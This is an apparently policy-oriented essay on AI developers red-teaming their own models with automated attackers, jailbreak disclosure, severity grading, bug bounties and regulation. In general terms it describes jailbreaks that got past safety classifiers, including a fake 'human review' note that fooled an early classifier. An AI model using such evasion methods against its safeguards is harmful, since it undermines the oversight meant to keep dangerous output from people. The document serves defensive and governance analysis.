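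The developer could instead run the attacker for the customer and hand over a report. OpenAI has done something like this with Andon Labs' vending machine. It disclosed the weaknesses that GPT-Red found, and new safeguards were being tested by July. But customers would have to show OpenAI their systems, which its competitors would be reluctant to do.

The case for wider access is that the people who most need a strong attacker often can't build one. A small company that connects an assistant to its customers' email faces the same prompt injections as OpenAI but doesn't have a frontier laboratory's computers. Outside researchers who test with weak attackers may call a system safe when a stronger attacker would break it. OpenAI defends its cyber programme by arguing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

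However, a small company can't retrain GPT-5.6 when it finds a weakness. It can limit what its assistant can do, but must otherwise wait for OpenAI. Each new user also adds a chance of a leak. If 100 organisations each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting in an intruder, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Access through OpenAI's servers would make an intrusion much less serious, because the intruder would get an account that OpenAI could close rather than a permanent copy of the model. The case for this kind of supervised access is reasonable, and much stronger than the case for releasing the weights.

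Developers have so far been more willing to share their targets than their attackers. Anthropic gave government red teams direct access to its classifiers' scores. OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent so CAISI's experts could look for weaknesses.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

In software security, people who find flaws and the companies responsible for fixing them settled on coordinated disclosure after years of conflict. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company, which gets a limited time to fix it before the finder publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988, passes reports to all the affected companies and helps arrange the timing. The deadline gives a company a reason to act, because the flaw will become public even if the company hasn't fixed it.

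That pressure disappears when a developer's own model finds the flaw. Anthropic is then the company that has found the problem and also has to fix it, and nobody outside knows there is anything to publish.

It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has a fix. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by changing a few lines, but Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. After researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison, objected that nobody could remove the capability behind that jailbreak without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

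Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show that the remaining prompts are easy to find, so a developer can still make attacks very difficult. But it means that a disclosure deadline can't depend on a complete fix, so the parties would have to agree on something measurable, such as the share of attempts that the new safeguards block.

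A developer that runs its model on its own servers can respond to a jailbreak by updating the model for every user at once, while a software company has to wait for customers to install a patch. Open-weight models lack this advantage because old copies remain in use.

Reporting a jailbreak can itself be dangerous. A researcher can often demonstrate a software flaw harmlessly, for example by using it to open the calculator on a test computer, but the evidence that a jailbreak unlocks weapons advice is the advice itself. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the MATS programme, reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI and had to redact the model's instructions for building a chemical weapon.

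### Attacks by the thousand

Anvil cut the time needed to find some weaknesses from weeks to hours, according to 智东西. Disclosure procedures that assume a person will read each report can't handle that speed. Under its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, Anthropic aims to have people review its reports and to send them no faster than maintainers can absorb them. It also aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch comes out.

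Suppose an attacker model produces 1,000 working jailbreaks and a specialist needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take one person about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, so the 45 days would run out before the specialist finished.

But most of those thousand attacks would be variations on a few ideas. Claude sorted Anvil's sampled attacks into 36 strategies, and a specialist could check one example of each in 12 hours. So coordinated disclosure could work if developers reported techniques rather than individual prompts. They could send the full set of prompts separately as data for training filters and testing fixes.

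### Grading severity

Developers also need to decide which techniques to report first. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government found that they had no agreed way to judge this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

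*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials considered the source of the warning highly credible, while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and complained that it had seen only verbal evidence. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four measures.

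| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

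The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw then, and no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak today would add no capability and rate CJS-0. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates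 CJS-4, the other extreme.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score very low, since weaker models could do the same. That result suits Anthropic, which helped write the scale just after arguing that the jailbreak was minor. But the principle seems sound, and CNAS independently proposed that assessors consider whether the unlocked capability is already available elsewhere. CNAS would also ask whether a jailbreak works for only one reply or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure this separately.

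The scale is less suited to attacks found by models. Anvil might need two hours to find an attack that would take specialists months. If Anthropic kept that attack secret, it would score zero for discoverability, even though another company's attacker might find it the same week. An attack that needs many retries also scores lower, but a program can retry thousands of times without help. Two of the scale's four measures could therefore understate the danger once strong attackers are common.

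The draft also covers only cybersecurity, and it measures what the attacker learns to do. That makes it a poor fit for GPT-Red's prompt injections, where the damage depends on what the victim's assistant can access. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than jailbreaking a model that controls a company's live systems, even with the same technique.

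A jailbreak scale could have the same weakness as CVSS, software security's standard severity score, which gave organisations a common way to describe severity but was a poor guide to which flaws they should fix first. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a system that gives more weight to circumstances. Resilient Cyber also wants a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security organisation, to own any jailbreak scale. Its author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, but it is reasonable to worry about companies grading their own failures.

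### What outsiders may report and publish

The rules for outsiders who find a jailbreak depend on the company and the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, praise Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though the programme doesn't pay. Finders can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other affected companies.

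Anthropic does pay for jailbreaks on biological weapons and similar subjects, but under stricter terms. Participants have to sign an NDA, and they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI's bounty has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

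They also claim that anyone outside these bounds has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly. This is a little too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers the public a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. But Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed the chemical weapons jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address, the only response was automated.

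Good-faith testers also take a legal risk, since trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Security researchers often rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take action against people who follow its testing rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is for people who look for flaws in its systems in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude those from their security programmes.

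Automated attackers make this gap more important. Anthropic can send its own models any number of hostile messages, but an outsider who runs HackAgent against Claude looks much like a criminal to Anthropic's monitoring. A safe harbour for automated testing might require testers to register their accounts and agree on a budget in advance. This would protect them from bans while still letting the developer investigate everyone else.

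Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. Testers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the problem was fixed or a deadline had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers what they found. Companies would publish their grading rules, and ideally an independent expert would hear appeals. Developers would lose little except the ability to keep embarrassing findings private.

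### Sharing between developers

Some developers already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement from March 2025 that covers weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies.

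The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. Sharing collections suits self-red-teaming because an attacker model produces attacks in bulk. But the Forum hasn't published how many attacks its members share or how quickly, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to report how much members use the arrangement. Sharing started among members only, though the Forum plans to try it with other frontier companies. Forum staff add that uncertainty about what companies may legally share can keep them from sharing.

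Two proposals would give the job to someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all the affected companies at once and publish how long they took to fix it. FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 by researchers from six American universities, is an early step in that direction. It sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when the public can be told.

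A government process would have more authority, but developers might be slower to use it. Anthropic had to shut off its two newest models within days of officials hearing about one jailbreak, and a company that expects such a response has a reason not to report the jailbreaks it finds. The NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so someone who finds a weakness might wonder whether the agency would always want it fixed. Anthropic has nevertheless promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing.

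### When an attack works on another company's model

GPT-Red's best-known attack works on a wide range of models, but there is no agreed rule on whom a developer in OpenAI's position must tell. The developer may not know which rivals' models are vulnerable, because checking would mean attacking those models, which their terms of use may forbid. A duty to warn would therefore require either permission for developers to test each other's models or a third party to test them. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the duty would also have to specify whether to warn the many businesses that build on a vulnerable model.

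How soon a developer should warn a rival about an attack depends largely on how soon somebody else would find it. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of finding it each month. If the developer waits six months to warn the rival, there is a 26% chance that outsiders will find it first (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). If it waits 45 days, the chance is about 7%. Unless the rival is quite likely to leak the warning, telling it early is safer, even before the developer has finished its own fix. The case for warning early would be stronger if there were better attackers outside the big companies.

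The hardest choice may be how much detail to give. A rival needs enough to reproduce the attack and test a fix, which is also enough to use it. Officials could often manage with the severity and a list of affected models, and the public with counts and repair times. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders publish a general description later while keeping the full prompts secret. That works when the prompt is hard to reconstruct, but for some jailbreaks a capable attacker model would need only the general description.

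## Can a developer's attacks on its own model prove that it is safe?

One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but failed attacks can't prove that it is secure, because a more skilled or more patient attacker might have succeeded. How reassuring the failures are depends on the attacker's skill, how long it tried and which routes it could use. Anthropic's red-teaming goal for 2026 is a useful case because the company wrote down in advance what would count as success.

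### The goal Anthropic set itself

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks with a method that would match or exceed the collective abilities of everyone in its bug bounty, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic also promised to report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty's hundreds of participants. The original wording is in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed.

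Anthropic's reason was that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could simulate with a bounty. It hoped to stay ahead even of state-sponsored teams. It was moderately confident that it would succeed, and described the goal as a research problem.

The archive gives 6 October as the completion date. On 19 October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal and removed it from the roadmap. The one-paragraph announcement gave the result of the 24 biology comparisons, the time Anvil had taken and Anthropic's own judgement that it had passed. The longer post on Anvil, which 智东西 covered on 13 November, came more than three weeks later.

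The test was narrower than the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the test used only biological weapons classifiers. The goal also referred to the testers' collective abilities, but Anthropic compared Anvil with the best human submission on each question. The 18 strategies that only people used therefore affected the result only if one of them produced the best human submission on a question.

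The testers may also have had a different goal. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks for universal jailbreaks. A tester looking for one might accept mediocre answers if the jailbreak worked on many questions, whereas Anvil could look for the most harmful answer to each question. This difference matters only if the bounties in the comparison were also for universal jailbreaks.

A target based on what people find also gets easier to beat as safeguards improve. If the testers had found nothing, Anvil would have won with one weak jailbreak.

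These problems probably don't change the conclusion, because Anvil won so consistently. But the conclusion is about Anvil's skill as an attacker, not the strength of the safeguards, and beating bounty testers doesn't show that Anvil could match a state's attacks. Anthropic doesn't claim that the result proves its models safe, and concedes in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

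### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check that Anthropic didn't quietly lower its target, because the archive keeps dated versions of each goal. They can also attack Anthropic's public models, as the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. But they can't run Anvil or rescore the jailbreaks that decided the contest. The human testers can't easily dispute the result either, since people in the biology bounty need Anthropic's permission to disclose what they found.

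Anthropic promised a report but didn't promise to publish it. Even the roadmap is public only in redacted form, though all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board, receive the full version. Anthropic says it wants to protect its intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. The second reason is strong here, because the evidence consists of working jailbreaks for questions about biological weapons. That is a reason to choose the judge carefully, but it doesn't justify having no judge. A government team could have scored both sides' jailbreaks in confidence, without knowing which were Anvil's.

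The objection to self-assessment is older than this result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reviewed the safety policy that requires the roadmap and argued that its contents are plans rather than commitments. Under that policy, Anthropic must make a strong argument that its models are acceptably safe, and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. Zvi asks whether people who trust Anthropic with that decision would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

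Zvi also acknowledges that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it. The red-teaming goal was more concrete than most of the policy, with a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have lost. Anthropic argues that public goals act as a "forcing function" that helps its departments work together on large projects. The goal may have helped, since Anthropic met it nearly three months early despite having been only moderately confident of achieving it. But the company is still not a neutral judge of the result.

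Outsiders also have this difficulty with benchmark results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results in the document Anthropic published with those models. Some depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula notes that this is common among frontier developers, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how it compares models.

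### What a run of failures proves

Suppose Anvil attacks Anthropic's next classifier and finds nothing. The simplest way to interpret that is to treat each attempt as an independent try with the same chance p of success. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce n failures 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n tries without a success, statisticians can be 95% confident that the chance of success per try is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three.

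Before Anthropic released Fable 5, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/100,000, or about one in 33,000. But a real attacker gets many tries. The table shows the attacker's chance of at least one success if the true rate equals that bound.

| Tries by the real attacker | Chance of at least one success |
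|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 95% |

The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But the test can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would nearly always succeed. The test is reassuring only about attackers who make far fewer.

The attempts aren't independent either. In another test, two expert teams sent more than 42,000 requests to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If each request were an independent try, the bound would be about one in 14,000. But finding a universal jailbreak takes more than one request, and each team's later requests depended on its earlier ones. If each team counts as one try, then n = 2 and the exact bound is 78%, so the result would be consistent with more than three-quarters of such teams succeeding.

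An attacker that learns is a more serious problem for the rule, because each failure can bring it closer to success. If a thief makes 900 failed attempts on a bicycle lock with 1,000 combinations, the rule of three puts the chance per try below 0.33%. That is reasonable if the thief picks combinations at random and forgets them. But a thief who crosses each one off has a 1% chance on the next try and is certain to open the lock within 100 more tries.

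The lock is an extreme case, because a language model has no fixed list of combinations. But Anvil does something similar when it probes a classifier for wording that gets through and builds on what it finds, and its early failures are part of that search.

Anthropic's test on hidden reasoning shows how misleading the bound can be. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first substantial leak. If they had stopped at 100,000, the rule of three would have put the chance of a leak below one in 33,000 per request. In its first 102,200 requests, Anvil succeeded on at least 38 tasks, or at least one per 2,700 requests, which is 12 times the bound. The bound would have been reasonable for the experts but badly wrong for Anvil, and a bound based on Anvil's failures could be just as wrong for a future attacker.

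### Attacks outside the test

A test also can't rule out attack routes it doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models with the bioweapon filters disabled. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

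Even if Anvil had failed against every version of the classifiers, this route would have been no safer, because the contractors didn't have to get past the classifiers. Red-teaming a filter provides evidence about the filter, but a claim that the model is safe must also cover everyone who can use the model without a filter.

The definition of a successful attack can also exclude some attacks. Anthropic reports that in 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. That would still be true if an attack had worked on four of them. Willison made this objection to the first bounty, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, arguing that a partial one would still reveal worrying gaps.

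Anthropic has good reasons to care most about universal jailbreaks, but someone who already knows most of the steps for building a weapon might need only one answer.

A negative result also applies only to the system tested. Anthropic's 2025 prototype withstood its bounty program, but the more practical version that followed was broken in less than a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the second test involved 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and $55,000 in rewards.

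Anthropic separately checked samples of its training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company no longer runs it routinely. That may be a sensible use of resources, but a check that finds nothing new could be either redundant or weak. Anthropic could find out which by planting faults in the samples and counting how many the check catches.

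### Government testers

Government testers can examine a system in confidence, and they don't profit from its release. The US government's CAISI and Britain's UK AISI have tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers under voluntary agreements, before and after deployment. According to Anthropic, the agencies found that a note falsely claiming human review could get text past an early classifier. One of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

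The testers had much more access than ordinary users. Besides the classifier scores and unprotected models mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave them descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, the exact requests that the classifiers were supposed to block, and the criteria for grading answers. The two sides were in contact every day during critical phases. Anthropic argues that without such information, testers would be "searching blindly for weaknesses".

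Deep access makes a failed attack more informative. If a skilled team can read the design and see every score but still can't get past the defenses, an outsider with less information will probably struggle too. The failed attack doesn't guarantee this, because the outsider might have a better attacker or a different idea. The access also depends on the developer's cooperation, and a team in daily contact with the developer may come to share its assumptions about where the dangers are.

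The developer may also be the public's only source for the result. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Weeks earlier, a jailbreak of the old safeguards had led the government to impose export controls. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on the jailbreak, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

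CAISI could be right about the safeguards even if Amazon's jailbreak worked, since strong safeguards can have a narrow gap. But "extraordinarily strong" isn't a measurement, and readers would learn more from how many hours CAISI spent testing, what attacker it used and what it failed to get from the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic called for a more standardised way to approve releases. It also promised selected government partners more early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities (Quartz, 2026).

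### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act doesn't require outside testers, but developers must describe any internal or external adversarial testing in their technical documentation.

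The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, goes further. Signatories must test whether their safeguards hold up under attacks such as jailbreaking. They must try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it would. Testers should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any or the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

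California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to check their safeguards. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply while reporting very little outside involvement. The law allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but the developer must explain them as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

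SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could therefore be fined up to $1 million for making up a red-teaming result, though probably not for an honest but generous grade of its own attacker.

The newest nationwide commitments in the United States are voluntary. Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor of internal controls might only confirm that a company has a red team, without attacking any model, so the Accord's value as a check on self-red-teaming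 depends heavily on what the standards require.

Neither the EU texts nor SB 53 specifically addresses automated attackers, and the Accord's two deadlines don't settle whether auditors must use one. But the EU's "state of the art" requirement could effectively oblige developers to use one. Anvil has beaten Anthropic's human testers so consistently that a developer of similar models would have trouble arguing that testing by people alone was state of the art.

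The rules also cover some attacks better than others. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A prompt injection that empties one person's mailbox falls far below that threshold, so a developer could comply without testing for most of the attacks GPT-Red generates.

### Proposals for stronger tests

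Regulators could set a minimum attack budget to stop developers from calling a model secure after brief, half-hearted testing. The rule would be easy to write and audit, but it would measure effort rather than skill. With a similar budget, Anvil completed far more of Anthropic's cybersecurity tasks than its predecessor did. A developer that wanted to pass could use the whole budget on the weaker attacker, and a budget that was demanding in 2026 might be trivial by 2028. Regulators would also have to specify the attacker's quality and revise both requirements regularly.

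Third parties could run the attacks instead. They would have less reason to go easy on the target, and an attacker model from another company might have different blind spots. But an outside tester also needs a strong attacker, and the best ones belong to developers. Fable 5 is of limited use for building one, because Anthropic aims to block it from hacking and red-teaming in cybersecurity until the company can better restrict such work to people it trusts. The tester could use an open-weight model, but its failure to break the target would be weaker evidence that the target is safe.

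It is also hard for testers to stay independent when the developer chooses and pays them. A tester who finds embarrassing problems may not get the next contract. Public funding or assignment by a regulator would reduce this pressure, but not the risk of leaks. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than external evaluators usually get. It is due to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such work, including who would pay for it and how evaluators would stay independent.

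An easier reform would require developers to report how strong their attacker was whenever they report that it failed. Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty was a version of this, since it gave outsiders some idea of what a failure by Anvil would mean. A fuller report would include the attacker's budget, its access to the target and its success rate at several budgets. It would also include results against a fixed reference system, so that readers could compare attackers from year to year.

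Developers could also plant weaknesses in a copy of the target and count how many the attacker finds. If the attacker found 27 out of 30, it would have missed 10% of the planted weaknesses. But people can plant only the kinds of weakness they already know about, so the miss rate for real weaknesses could be much higher. Developers could also choose weaknesses that are easy to find, which is a good reason to let an outside evaluator plant them.

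Publishing an attacker's strength could also help criminals decide which company to target and how much to spend. To limit this risk, developers could give a regulator the detailed figures and publish only ranges. The risk seems acceptable, because criminals can already learn a lot by attacking the public models. This proposal should probably come first of the three, because without some measure of the attacker's strength, a regulator can't choose a sensible minimum budget or tell whether an outside auditor who found nothing was any good.
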